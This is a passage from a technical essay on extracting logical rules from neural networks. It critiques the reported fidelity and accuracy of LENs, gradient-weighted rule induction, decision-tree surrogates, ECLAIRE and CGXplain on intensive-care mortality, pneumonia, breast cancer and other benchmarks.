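Neither paper gives the share of patients who died, so readers can't calculate how accurate it would be to always predict survival. In Raffa's file, 283 of the 1,776 patients (15.9%) died within 28 days, according to a tutorial for ehrapy, a Python package for analysing health records. If the share was the same in the papers' data, always predicting survival would be right for 84.1% of patients, which is better than every model in the table.

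It would be odd for six trained models to do worse than a constant answer, and the published scores suggest that the death rate was higher than 15.9%. By the same F1 arithmetic, the rule list's accuracy of 76.40% and average F1 of 70.59% imply that it correctly predicted death for about 16.0% of all patients. If only 15.9% of patients died, the list predicted every death and all of its errors were false alarms, which is very hard to believe.

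Dropping incomplete records may have removed more survivors than deaths. Alternatively, the label may not have been death within 28 days. Averages in the ehrapy tutorial imply that about 28% of the patients died at some point during follow-up, and Barbiero and colleagues describe the task only as telling recovering patients from dying ones. If the label was death at any point during follow-up, always predicting survival would score about 72%, and the models would beat that by four to eight points, which looks much more normal. This is a guess that only the original code and data could confirm.

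The same gap affects fidelity, because the baseline depends on how many deaths the network predicted. The rules from the ReLU network have a fidelity of 75.62%, which is better than always predicting survival only if the network predicted death for more than 24.4% of patients. A network trained for accuracy could easily predict fewer deaths than this, even with a true death rate of 28%. The papers don't report fidelity separately for predicted deaths and predicted survivals.

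The explanation score is an average F1. A rule that never predicts death has an F1 of zero on deaths, so it must score below 50%. The ReLU network's rules score 70.28%, so they pick out many of the patients who die. The ψ network's rules score 49.51%, no better than a constant answer could score, and agree with their network about half the time.

### Where the agreement is lost

The MIMIC-II inputs seem to be yes/no features already, so rounding graded scores to true or false, the main source of error in the |x₁ − x₂| example, probably causes no error here. In Barbiero and colleagues' paper, the visible part of the MIMIC-II tree splits every feature at exactly 0.5, as software does with columns of zeros and ones. The tree for the digit images, where the inputs are graded scores, splits at values such as 0.54 and 0.09.

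Because the inputs are yes/no, an OR of 90-literal minterms, one for each recorded patient the network predicts will die, would match the network on all recorded patients, but it would be unreadable. The disagreement must come from the steps that shorten the rule, which are pruning concepts and discarding rare ANDs, and from test patients whose combination of features did not occur in the extraction data.

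The μ network helps to separate these causes. It discards concepts during training, for the whole network, so extraction has no important concept left to prune. Its rules still disagree with it on 11.6% of patients, and most of that disagreement must come from discarded ANDs and new combinations. The ReLU network's rules disagree with it on 24.4% of patients. Pruning separately for each patient probably causes the extra 13 points or so, but the two networks also differ in other ways, so this split is rough.

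Per-patient pruning is a bad match for mortality because many moderate causes add to the risk of death. The ehrapy tutorial fits a logistic regression to Raffa's file. The regression is a single linear formula, as a ReLU network is within one activation pattern. Two of the features are the first-day severity scores SAPS and SOFA. The table applies the LEN pruning test to six of the regression's weights.

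| Feature | Weight | Share of largest weight | Kept at the 0.5 cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 2.06 | 1.00 | yes |
| SAPS in the top fifth | 1.37 | 0.67 | yes |
| SOFA in the top fifth | 0.89 | 0.43 | no |
| Respiratory disease | 0.72 | 0.35 | no |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.55 | 0.27 | no |
| Cancer | 0.49 | 0.24 | no |

The weights of the four features that fail the test add up to 2.65, more than the weight for stroke. By this formula, a patient with all four and no stroke is at higher risk than an otherwise identical patient with only the stroke, but the pruned explanation would omit all four. This is the 0111 case from the four-concept example, with diagnoses in place of x₂, x₃ and x₄.

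### Why digits and democracies are easier

The ReLU and μ networks both had higher fidelity on all of Ciravegna and colleagues' other tasks.

| Task | ReLU accuracy (%) | ReLU fidelity (%) | μ fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 99.88 | 99.85 | 99.83 |
| Electoral democracy or not | 92.08 | 96.36 | 94.73 |
| Bird species | 92.29 | 89.28 | 95.21 |
| Intensive-care mortality | 80.11 | 75.62 | 88.37 |

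On the digit task, an image classifier first scores each picture for the ten digits, and the network that the rules explain takes only those ten scores as input. Usually one score is near 1 and the others are near 0, so almost every picture falls into one of ten rows of the truth table, and the data include many examples of each. A short, exact formula also exists. The μ network's rule is that a digit is even if and only if it is not one, three, five, seven or nine.

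The democracy task's label is also close to being defined by its inputs. The inputs are indices such as free elections and freedom of expression, and the label comes from a higher-level index of electoral democracy in the same data set. The ReLU network's printed rule requires four of the input indices to be high, which is similar to how a political scientist might define electoral democracy.

Death in intensive care has no such definition, and patients with similar records have different outcomes. A network that is right on only 80% of patients probably has many whose final sum is close to the threshold, where dropping a few small weights is enough to change the prediction. Combinations of features also rarely repeat. *A hybrid modeling framework for generalizable and interpretable predictions of ICU mortality* (Samadi, Guzman-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about diagnosis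 codes and, because they are yes/no data, treats any prediction for a combination absent from the training data as essentially an extrapolation. With 90 features and perhaps a thousand patients, nearly every new patient has such a combination, and when the network and the rule disagree, the training data give no evidence of which is right.

### Reading the rules as medicine

Ciravegna and colleagues print what they call some of the best rules for each model. Put into words, the MIMIC-II rules are:

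| Model | Predicts death if and only if |
|---|---|
| μ network | stroke, high age and no atrial fibrillation |
| ReLU network | stroke, high age, no atrial fibrillation, and a first SAPS score that is neither low nor high |
| ψ network | stroke, or normal blood urea nitrogen, or a high first SAPS score |
| Bayesian rule list | stroke, age not low, SAPS score not low, and either respiratory disease or high age |

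The tree's rule was too long to print. Stroke and age belong in any such list. In Raffa's file, a regression that adjusts for the other features gives patients with stroke about eight times the odds of death. Patients who died within 28 days were 73 years old on average, and the others were 51.

The remaining conditions are stranger. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises the odds of death by about 70% in the regression, but the ReLU rule predicts death for an old stroke patient without it and survival for the same patient with it. A higher SAPS score means a sicker patient, and the odds of death are about four times as high in the top fifth of scores as in the bottom fifth. Yet the ReLU rule predicts death for an old stroke patient with a middling score and survival for one with a high score.

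The "no atrial fibrillation" in a stroke patient's explanation may be a misleading negation, like those Jain and colleagues found with "C#" and ".NET". If the network gives atrial fibrillation a large positive weight, the concept survives pruning, and the explanation for a stroke patient without the condition includes its negation. A doctor who took this as a description of the network could then wrongly conclude that it had learned something badly wrong. Jain and colleagues' flip test would show whether the negation is misleading, but the two MIMIC-II papers predate it.

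The "only if" half of these rules is also a strong claim, because three of the four printed rules require a stroke. In Raffa's file, only about four in ten of the patients who died within 28 days had had a stroke, so any rule that requires one misses more than half of those deaths. The printed rules are also far from typical. The ReLU rule has five literals, while the ReLU network's rules had an average complexity of 39.5, so the 75.62% fidelity mostly describes longer rules.

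The ψ network's rule predicts death whenever blood urea nitrogen is normal, a sign that the kidneys are clearing waste. In Raffa's file the average level was higher among those who died (26 against 18), so the rule has the relationship backwards. Barbiero and colleagues' rules also mention a "normal" hour of admission and a "normal" value for the type of intensive-care unit, a column that contains only 0 and 1. The labels seem to come from an automatic procedure that divides each column's values into ranges, so "normal" or "high" may not match a clinical threshold.

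Each class also gets its own rule, and the two rules can be inconsistent. For the entropy network, Barbiero and colleagues print one rule for recovery (no liver disease, no stroke and no cancer) and another for death (cancer, or high age with a first-day volume of intravenous fluid outside the normal range). An 80-year-old with none of the three diseases and an abnormal fluid volume satisfies both rules. A 40-year-old with a stroke and no cancer satisfies neither. Both rules use "if and only if", so they cannot both be true of a classifier that gives each patient exactly one answer.

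### Explaining a separate black box

In a second experiment on the same data, Ciravegna and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network for the task, treated it as a black box, and trained each LEN to imitate its outputs. Fidelity here is the agreement between the extracted rule and the black box. It can drop at two points, when the LEN fails to match the black box and when the rule fails to match the LEN.

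The ReLU network matched the black box on 80.00% of patients, and the rules extracted from it matched on 74.14%, so most of the rules' disagreement with the black box was already present in the network. An 80% match is poor for imitation, because the network only had to reproduce a function that a similar network had already computed, without the randomness of which patients live or die. The likely causes are the small sample and the large number of features. The rules were also longer than in the main experiment, at 61.3 terms. The ψ network's rules matched the black box on 55.72% of patients, and one of them is the short rule "death if and only if stroke and high age".

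Part of this second set of results looks unreliable. The μ network's explanation score, fidelity, complexity and consistency are identical in the two experiments to the second decimal, as are their standard errors. The tree's figures are also all identical, although the tree predicts deaths in one experiment and the black box's answers in the other. Either some figures were carried over from one experiment to the other by mistake, or the runs were not separate. The printed μ rules do differ, however. The main experiment's rule requires atrial fibrillation to be absent, while the black-box experiment's rule requires it to be present, along with a stroke, a SAPS score that is not high and a weight outside the normal band.

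The published results are not enough to tell whether the reversal on atrial fibrillation reflects a real difference between the black box and the μ network or chance in which patients' ANDs survived the selection. The networks were trained to predict the same deaths, or a copy of them, and consistency between runs was only 71.43% for the μ network and lower for every other model.

### Mortality models since 2021

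Samadi and colleagues later tried to make a mortality model readable by fixing its structure before training. Their model predicts death among ventilated patients with influenza or pneumonia from diagnosis codes, using five small modules whose outputs feed a final one. They used medical knowledge to group the codes. The kidney module, for example, receives only sepsis and renal failure, so its truth table has four rows, and the infection module has four inputs and sixteen rows. The 1,391 patients from the hospital where they trained the model can cover tables of that size reasonably well. The ψ network also limits each unit to a few inputs, but its training procedure chooses them, and the units in its later layers have no medical meaning.

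They then tested the model at four other German hospitals. Mortality across the five ranged from 23.1% to 64.2%, and liver failure from 3.7% to 51.4% of patients. A fidelity figure is an average over one mix of patients, and that mix can vary this much between hospitals in the same country. A rule that matches its network on 88% of patients at the MIMIC-II hospital in Boston could match it much more or less often elsewhere, even if the network stayed the same.

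Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, used several standard models rather than formulas to predict deaths in hospital among 12,841 heart-failure patients from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-II. Since 1,879 of the patients died, always predicting survival would be 85.4% accurate. They measured performance by AUC rather than accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. It doesn't depend on the share of deaths, and a constant prediction scores 0.5. Adding information from a medical ontology, a structured vocabulary that links diseases to broader categories, raised the AUC from 0.74–0.77 to 0.84–0.88.

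They explain each prediction with SHAP, which divides it into a contribution from every feature. A language model then combines these contributions with the patient's notes and reference material to write a paragraph for the doctor. The paragraphs scored 0.85 on their measures of explanation quality, compared with 0.50 for the raw SHAP output. SHAP has no cut-off at half the largest weight, so it keeps the many moderate causes that LEN pruning removes. But a reader can't apply a paragraph about one patient to other patients and count how often it matches the model's prediction, which is the check that exposed the weakness of the MIMIC-II rules.

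## Rules fitted from outside: hospital mortality from clinical notes, and two diagnostic networks

Fitting a surrogate requires only the network's outputs, so the method works on any architecture and at any size. However, the surrogate can give the same outputs as the network for different reasons. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) warn in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* that the two may "fit different curves". If doctors nearly always order two tests together, the network may rely on one test and the surrogate on the other, and almost no case in the data would reveal the difference.

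### Weighting the words by the network's gradients

The same team tried to narrow this gap in an earlier paper, *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018). They still fit rules to the network's outputs, but they first rewrite the inputs using the network's gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. In a ReLU network it comes from the linear formulas for the case's activation pattern, which LENs also use, so the method is not purely pedagogical.

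For each case, the program computes the gradient of the network's output for the predicted class. It multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value and keeps only the sign. A feature gets the value 1 if it pushed towards the predicted class, −1 if it pushed against it, and usually 0 only if it is absent. The program keeps the 1,000 most important features and passes them to RIPPER, a standard rule-learning algorithm. RIPPER adds conditions to a rule one at a time, trims those that don't help on cases set aside for pruning, removes the cases the rule covers, and starts on the next rule.

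The 2018 paper tests this on newsgroup posts about space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. The network took 30,346 word features as input and had two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. Fidelity, scored as the average F1 over the four topics, was 0.80. The rule list for electronics shows how many posts each rule covers and how many it gets right, which is enough to reconstruct the comparison with the network.

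| | Rules: electronics | Rules: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: electronics | 264 | 147 | 411 |
| Network: other | 34 | 1,134 | 1,168 |
| Total | 298 | 1,281 | 1,579 |

The rules and the network agree on 1,398 posts, or 88.5%, while a rule that never predicted "electronics" would agree with the network on 74.0%. The rules catch 64% of the posts that the network labels "electronics", and 89% of the posts that the rules label "electronics" have the same label from the network.

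The total of 1,579 is also the size of the test set (about 395 posts for each topic). Sushil and colleagues fitted the rules to the network's answers on the test posts and then scored them on the same posts, so 0.80 doesn't measure how well the rules predict the network on new text. RIPPER's output also depended heavily on its settings and random seed, with standard deviations of 10 to 18 points in the score for each topic. The 0.80 comes from the highest-scoring rule list of many runs, which they kept because they wanted to describe this network's predictions and didn't plan to reuse the rules elsewhere. Rule lists that scored within a point of the best one classified 94% to 97% of posts the same way but had only 50% to 79% of their rules in common.

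### The network's answer inside the inputs

A bigger problem with the score is that the sign of a feature depends on which class the network predicted, so the rewritten inputs contain information about the network's answer.

In a two-class network, for example, the word "circuit" might always raise the score for electronics and lower the score for the other class. The program takes the gradient of the output for the class the network chose, so the word gets the value 1 if the network assigns the post to electronics and −1 if it assigns the post to the other class. Among posts that contain the word, "circuit = 1" is therefore true exactly when the network's answer is electronics. A rule built on this condition always matches the network's answer, even if other words in the post decided it.

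With four classes the link is looser, but the electronics list is much as one would expect, with rules such as "circuit = 1" (right on 32 of 32 posts), "battery = 1" (23 of 23) and "voltage = 1" (8 of 8). A reader would naturally take these for rules about words, but applying them to a new post requires running the network and computing the gradients, by which point the network has already classified the post.

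The 2020 paper fixes the other weakness by learning the rules on training data and scoring them on test data, but it keeps the signs relative to the predicted class. Its networks are recurrent and read a note word by word, and its features are short phrases. Sushil and colleagues compare their rules with a plain surrogate whose only inputs are whether each phrase is present. The scores are average F1 against the network's predictions.

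| Task | Gradient-weighted rules | Plain surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial sepsis notes (one of four networks) | 99.97 with 2 rules | 83.19 with 26 rules |
| Sepsis from discharge notes | 97.9 with 16 rules | 61.7 with 825 rules |
| Sepsis from other notes | 77.3 with 196 rules | did not finish in several weeks |

In the artificial notes, a patient counts as septic if the note affirms an infection and at least two of six signs of inflammation. Two rules seem too few for that, since six signs make 15 pairs. The network may have learned something simpler, but I would guess that the signs explain much of the result. The plain surrogate was also at a disadvantage because it used the most frequent phrases instead of the ones that influenced the network's output. Even so, 61.7 is probably closer to how well a person with a rule list could predict the network's answer from a discharge note,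 and a list that never predicted sepsis would score just under 50.

### What the rules revealed about hospital notes

The gradient-weighted rules can still show which phrases the network uses and whether each makes a prediction more or less likely. On discharge notes, the first rule predicts sepsis from the phrase "sepsis major surgical" and is right on all 209 training cases it covers. The network was largely detecting diagnoses that doctors had already written down. About 70% of septic patients' discharge notes mention sepsis directly, compared with 13% of other patients' notes. Sushil and colleagues suggest deleting such mentions before training a new model.

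The mortality network is harder to judge. Its data are notes from MIMIC-III, a later release of the intensive-care database, and its inputs are medical entities such as drugs, symptoms and procedures found in the notes. On a poster, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, in *Rule induction for global explanation of neural nets*, print one rule for it:

physical examination = high ∧ pregnancy with medical condition = high → dies within hospital.

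The rule covers 222 patients and is right on 221. The leak described above would produce a near-perfect count in any case, because "high" means that the entity pushed towards the predicted outcome. The direction is more informative. Mentions of a pregnancy with a medical condition seem to push this network towards predicting death, and it is hard to believe that pregnancy explains over 200 predicted deaths in intensive care. The software that finds entities may have misread a common abbreviation, but that is a guess. In a 2020 talk, *Lessons learned from clinical language processing*, Sushil said that some learned patterns match medical knowledge while others reflect biases in the data set, but did not say which group this rule belongs to.

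The poster, the talk and the team's conference abstract, *Rule induction for global explanation of neural networks*, give no fidelity figure for the mortality rules. The fidelity of 0.8 on the poster is for the newsgroup posts. The 2020 paper also criticizes the 2018 method for not supporting networks with only two answers, such as a mortality network. RIPPER produces rules for the rarer answer and leaves the more common one to a final "else", so the rules don't explain why the network predicts that a patient will survive.

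### A decision tree compiled into logic

In *From MLPs to Logic* (July 2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie train an ordinary feedforward network on tables of measurements, fit a decision tree to its predictions as a surrogate, and turn each path from root to leaf into a rule. A rule might be "malignant if worst area is above one threshold and worst texture is above another". The tree chooses the thresholds, so the method avoids the fixed cut at 0.5 that made LENs less accurate on graded inputs.

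Alsowail and colleagues then compile the rules into a second network, in which each unit computes a comparison, an AND or an OR. This network can only give answers that follow from the rules. They present this as a structural guarantee, but it does not extend to the original network, which the tree only approximates, as they acknowledge.

They tested the procedure on the Wisconsin breast cancer data (569 cases with 30 measurements each) and on a health survey with diabetes as the label. Because the full rule sets were long, they also tried three ways of shortening them. The first removes one, two or three rules at a time and checks the accuracy after each removal. The second ranks rules by how important their features are in the tree. The third ranks them by Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a rule's effect on the output over all possible subsets of the other rules.

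| Version | Breast cancer: accuracy | Possible fidelity | Diabetes: accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.94 | – | 0.77 | – |
| All rules | 0.89 (14 rules) | 0.83–0.95 | 0.72 (31 rules) | 0.49–0.95 |
| Three rules removed | 0.92 (11 rules) | 0.86–0.98 | 0.73 (28 rules) | 0.50–0.96 |
| Chosen by feature importance | 0.90 (5 rules) | 0.84–0.96 | 0.66 (11 rules) | 0.43–0.89 |
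| Chosen by Shapley value | 0.92 (4 rules) | 0.86–0.98 | 0.73 (8 rules) | 0.50–0.96 |

Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity and list it among the measures they report, but their results tables leave it out. The fidelity columns here therefore give ranges, calculated from the accuracies of the network and the rules using the inequality that links accuracy and fidelity. For breast cancer, the range is narrow enough to be reassuring. For diabetes, the eight rules might match the network on as few as half of people or as many as 96%.

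Using accuracy to decide how to shorten the rules makes this gap matter more. As with LENs, it can delete a rule that correctly describes one of the network's mistakes. Correcting an answer brings the rules closer to the network only if the network got that case right. On breast cancer the network is right 94% of the time, so most corrections will probably bring the rules closer to it. On diabetes it is wrong for nearly a quarter of people, so corrections are more likely to move the rules away from it. Ranking rules by Shapley value doesn't solve this, because it measures each rule's influence on the compiled rules' own output.

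The gains from shortening are also small. The accuracies listed for the breast cancer removals (0.877, 0.888, 0.894, 0.900, 0.906) all correspond to whole numbers of correct cases out of 171, which would be a 30% test split of the 569 cases. Alsowail and colleagues therefore seem to have used the test cases to choose which rules to drop. The rise from 0.89 to 0.92 amounts to five or six patients and comes from the best of 469 trial removals, so some of it is likely to be luck.

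Some of the original loss may come from translating the tree into rules, not from the tree itself. Two of the 14 breast cancer rules have a single condition, one on texture and one on fractal dimension. They can't both be full paths in one decision tree, because every path starts with the test at the root, so two one-condition paths would have to test the same feature. The extraction software probably printed an ordered list, in which a later rule applies only when the earlier ones fail, while the compiled network applies all the rules at once. This would also explain the "conflicting" rules that Alsowail and colleagues found, since each case follows exactly one path in a tree and full paths can't conflict. They don't report the tree's own accuracy, which would settle the question.

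### Asthma and pneumonia

Sushil and colleagues open the 2018 paper with a medical example that is now a standard argument for rule extraction. In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on data from 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on 4,352 others. One was a neural network, and another was a rule learner that produced 738 candidate rules and selected between 90 and 427 of them for each model.

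Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, penalised the rule learner more for calling a patient low-risk who then died than for the opposite mistake. At a penalty ratio of 30 to 1, it labelled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died, which is about the 1% error rate the project's doctors wanted. Its overall accuracy was only 44.6%, compared with 89.6% from calling everyone low-risk, so accuracy would have been a poor guide to choosing the model.

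Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that, on one of the project's data sets, the rule learner produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model that used the pattern to decide who could stay at home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk. Ambrosino and colleagues had already pointed out in 1995 that the data covered only hospital patients, so the rules depended on the assumption that people who did well in hospital would do as well at home.

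The neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team decided not to use them on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". The team could have repaired the networks for asthma, for example by removing that feature and retraining, but they worried about patterns nobody had found, such as a similar one for pregnant women.

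This was an inference about the networks, because Cooper and colleagues fitted the rules to the patients' outcomes, not to the network's answers. The rules were therefore not a surrogate for the network, and no fidelity figure compares the two. The inference is still a good one, because logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight, and a pattern found by very different methods is probably strong enough in the data for a neural network to find too. But the rule could not show how much the network relied on asthma, or whether it did so for all patients or only for young ones. If there had been no rule about pregnancy, the network could still have learned a pattern involving it.

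One could have tested the network directly by switching asthma from "yes" to "no" in each patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk went up. But someone would first have had to suspect the asthma input, and the rule raised that suspicion.

A surrogate fitted to the network might have been worse at revealing the asthma pattern. Suppose that 5% of the 4,352 test patients have asthma and that the feature changes the network's yes/no answer for a fifth of them. A surrogate that ignores asthma would disagree with the network on only about 44 patients because of it, which lowers fidelity by about one percentage point. An algorithm that shortens rules would probably drop asthma, and the resulting rules could have 99% fidelity while omitting the pattern that made the network dangerous.

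Describing a network and finding bad patterns in its training data are therefore different tasks. Describing the network requires rules fitted to its outputs, including its mistakes, and scored by fidelity. To find bad patterns in the data, it makes more sense to fit rules to the true outcomes, keep the rare and odd ones, and show them to a doctor. High fidelity doesn't help with this second task unless someone also judges the content of the rules. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) points out that the pneumonia model predicted actual deaths accurately, but doctors needed the risk each patient would face if all patients received the same care. A rule that asthma lowers the risk of death could have been perfectly faithful to that network and also true of the hospital records.

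Later work on the pneumonia data mostly stopped trying to explain a black-box network. Caruana and colleagues trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression on the same patients. Its curves showed the asthma pattern and two similar ones that the original project had missed, for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an editing tool that the researchers used to set the asthma effect in such a model to zero. They call this a conservative repair because asthma arguably should raise the risk.

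Surrogates can also find strong traces of medical decisions. *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning* (2018) fits a tree to a recurrent network that predicts death in intensive care from past medical records. The most relevant diagnosis in the tree is a code for convalescence and palliative care, with a mortality of 85.3%. Sushil's 2020 talk lists "dnr" (do not resuscitate) among the most important terms for a network predicting death in hospital. Both networks are probably right about these patients, but largely because a doctor had already recorded that they were likely to die.

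## Rules built through the hidden layers: ECLAIRE and its successors

A decision tree, the usual surrogate, can miss a pattern that the network has learned well. A tree grows one cut at a time, always choosing the single-feature cut that best separates yes cases from no cases. Suppose that ten features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the answer is yes when exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Cutting the first feature at 0.5 leaves half yes and half no on both sides. No other cut does better, so the tree may stop before its first cut and produce no rules.

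The hidden layers can make the search easier. In the |x₁ − x₂| network, the answer is yes exactly when one of the two hidden units outputs at least 0.5, so a tree that splits on the hidden units needs only two cuts. Describing one hidden unit in terms of the inputs is also easier than describing the whole answer. The unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can reach 0.5 only if x₁ is at least 0.5, so a cut on x₁ helps immediately.

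### Why the early methods grew too large

DeepRED (2016) and its optimised version REM-D (2021) work backwards from the output. They fit a tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer and turn each path into a rule, such as "yes if unit 3 is above 0.4 and unit 7 is at most 1.2". They then replace each condition separately with rules about the previous layer, and repeat this until the rules contain only input features.

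Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the growth of these rule sets to the replacement step. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each can be met in ten ways, each an AND of three conditions on the previous layer. Replacing the three conditions gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules with up to nine conditions each. One layer further back, each of those rules could become 10⁹ rules, for a total of 10¹². Pruning keeps the number below this in practice, but the running time is still exponential in the number of layers.

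The multiplication also makes the result erratic, because a small change in the data can change each tree, and these changes compound. On one task, REM-D produced an average of 3,337 rules, with a standard deviation of 6,281.

### How ECLAIRE avoids the multiplication

ECLAIRE, proposed by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, replaces all of a rule's conditions at once. It first runs the network on the training cases and records the network's answers and every hidden unit's output. For each hidden layer, it then fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from that layer's outputs, and extracts rules from the tree.

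It then takes one of these rules, say "yes if unit 3 is above 0.4 and unit 7 is at most 1.2", and marks each training case true if both conditions hold and false otherwise. A second tree learns to predict the mark from the input features. Each path in this tree that ends in "true" becomes a final rule with the conclusion "yes". In the example above, a three-condition rule might become ten rules instead of a thousand.

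ECLAIRE does this for every rule from every hidden layer and puts the results in one collection. The rules that apply to a new case vote on the answer, and a case that no rule covers gets a default answer. Since ECLAIRE never substitutes one layer's rules into another's, the rule counts add instead of multiplying. A tree fitted to N cases has at most N leaves, so each layer yields at most N rules, and each rule requires fitting one more tree. With the C5.0 tree algorithm, the running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers and m is the number of units in the widest layer.

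Fidelity can drop at three points. The first tree only approximates the mapping from a layer to the network's output, the second only approximates the hidden condition, and the vote can override a correct rule. The second approximation has the staircase problem from the |x₁ − x₂| example, because a condition on a hidden unit usually has a slanted boundary in the input space. DeepRED and REM-D stack one such approximation for every layer.

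ECLAIRE uses only the units' outputs, not their weights, so it isn't limited to ReLU networks. The networks in three of the experiments below (XOR and the two breast cancer tasks) used tanh, a smooth activation function with outputs between −1 and 1.

### ECLAIRE against a plain surrogate

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested ECLAIRE on six tasks. XOR is the ten-feature problem described above, with 1,000 cases. The two breast cancer tasks are to predict, from the activity of about 1,000 genes, whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors and whether it is lobular or ductal. MAGIC and MiniBooNE are particle-physics data sets with 19,020 and 130,065 cases, and the last task is to recognise the 26 capital letters. The plain surrogate is C5.0 fitted to the network's predictions. Each cell gives fidelity, the number of rules and the extraction time.

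| Task | Plain surrogate | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.2%, 3,337 rules, 116 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s |
| Breast cancer, receptors | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 1,573 rules, 155 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s |
| Breast cancer, type | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.4%, 71 rules, 129 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s |
| MAGIC | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.1%, 3,617 rules, 356 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s |
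| MiniBooNE | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 87.3%, 1,183 rules, 2,981 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
| Letters | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.0%, 13,144 rules, 1,577 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

ECLAIRE is clearly an improvement on REM-D, though the comparison was a little uneven. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report each method's best setting on the test cases, but on breast cancer they tried 14 settings for ECLAIRE and the surrogate and only three for REM-D, which took longer to run.

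The comparison with the plain surrogate is much closer. Except on XOR, ECLAIRE leads by at most two points, and it trails on letters. On MiniBooNE it leads by half a point, but it uses ten times as many rules and takes 49 minutes to compute instead of 87 seconds.

On the receptor task, ECLAIRE's rules are 94.1% accurate, compared with 92.7% for the surrogate's rules and 97.9% for the network. About 76% of the tumours belong to the larger class, so all three do much better than always predicting that class. On the tumour-type task, neither the network (91.2%) nor ECLAIRE's rules (88.9%) beat always answering "ductal", which would be right for 91.3% of patients.

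ECLAIRE and the surrogate differ more in AUC than in accuracy here. For rules that output only yes or no, AUC is the average of the shares of the two classes that the rules classify correctly. Together with the accuracies, the AUCs of 77.4 for ECLAIRE and 72.5 for the surrogate imply that ECLAIRE's rules recognise about 63% of the lobular tumours and the surrogate's about 54%, a difference of about 14 patients out of 147. This is the best sign in these results that the hidden layers help with a rare class, although the AUCs vary by about four points between test sets.

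One of the reported network accuracies must be wrong. The MiniBooNE network is listed at 97.9% ± 0.3, the same as the receptor network. Rules with 94.6% fidelity to a network that accurate would be at least 92.5% accurate, but the MiniBooNE rules are 91.4% accurate.

On the letters dataset, each hidden rule holds for only a small share of the cases, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that C5.0 struggles with such unbalanced labels. When they let ECLAIRE treat the input features as another layer, which roughly adds a plain surrogate to the vote, fidelity rose to 64.7%, the highest in the comparison. They also found that ECLAIRE could skip some hidden layers with little loss of fidelity, so the layers seem to provide much the same information.

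### CGXplain

*CGXPLAIN* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) replaces the trees with column generation, a technique from mathematical optimisation. It looks for the OR of ANDs with the lowest total of errors plus a penalty for every rule and every term. There are too many possible ANDs to list, so the solver starts with a few and finds their best combination. The solution also gives a value for each case, which is how much the total would fall if another AND covered it. The solver uses these values to find a new AND that would lower the total, adds it and solves again, until no such AND remains.

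CGXplain has two versions. The first is a pure surrogate that applies column generation to the inputs and the network's predictions. The second starts from the surrogate's rules and marks the training cases where their predictions differ from the network's. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict these disagreements from the layer's outputs. It translates each hidden rule directly into input features by trying combinations of thresholded features and choosing the one that best matches the rule. It keeps the translated rule only if fidelity increases.

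CGXplain's rule sets are short because it penalises every term and discards hidden rules that don't help, whereas ECLAIRE keeps them all. On XOR, CGXplain uses 10 terms and ECLAIRE 263. On MAGIC the figures are 12 and 1,513, although 12 is probably too low, since the table lists the same number of terms for both versions of CGXplain despite their different numbers of rules. The reduction is smaller on breast cancer: 22 terms against 138 for receptors, and 32 against 75 for tumour type. The last reduction is 57%, well short of the "more than 80%" in the paper's summary.

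Hemker and colleagues also reran the extraction with different random seeds on the same network and data. CGXplain returned identical rules each time, while ECLAIRE's changed. Retraining the network or splitting the data differently still changes CGXplain's rules.

The fidelity comparison with ECLAIRE is less reliable. ECLAIRE's fidelity and accuracy on four tasks match the 2021 figures to the decimal, so they seem to come from the 2021 networks, while CGXplain's come from newly trained ones. On the fifth task, predicting whether a homeowner will repay a credit line (the FICO data), the fidelity and accuracy columns look swapped for both ECLAIRE and C5.0.

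### How much fidelity the hidden layers add

The two versions of CGXplain use the same learner on the same networks, so comparing them isolates the effect of using the hidden layers better than comparing ECLAIRE with C5.0 does.

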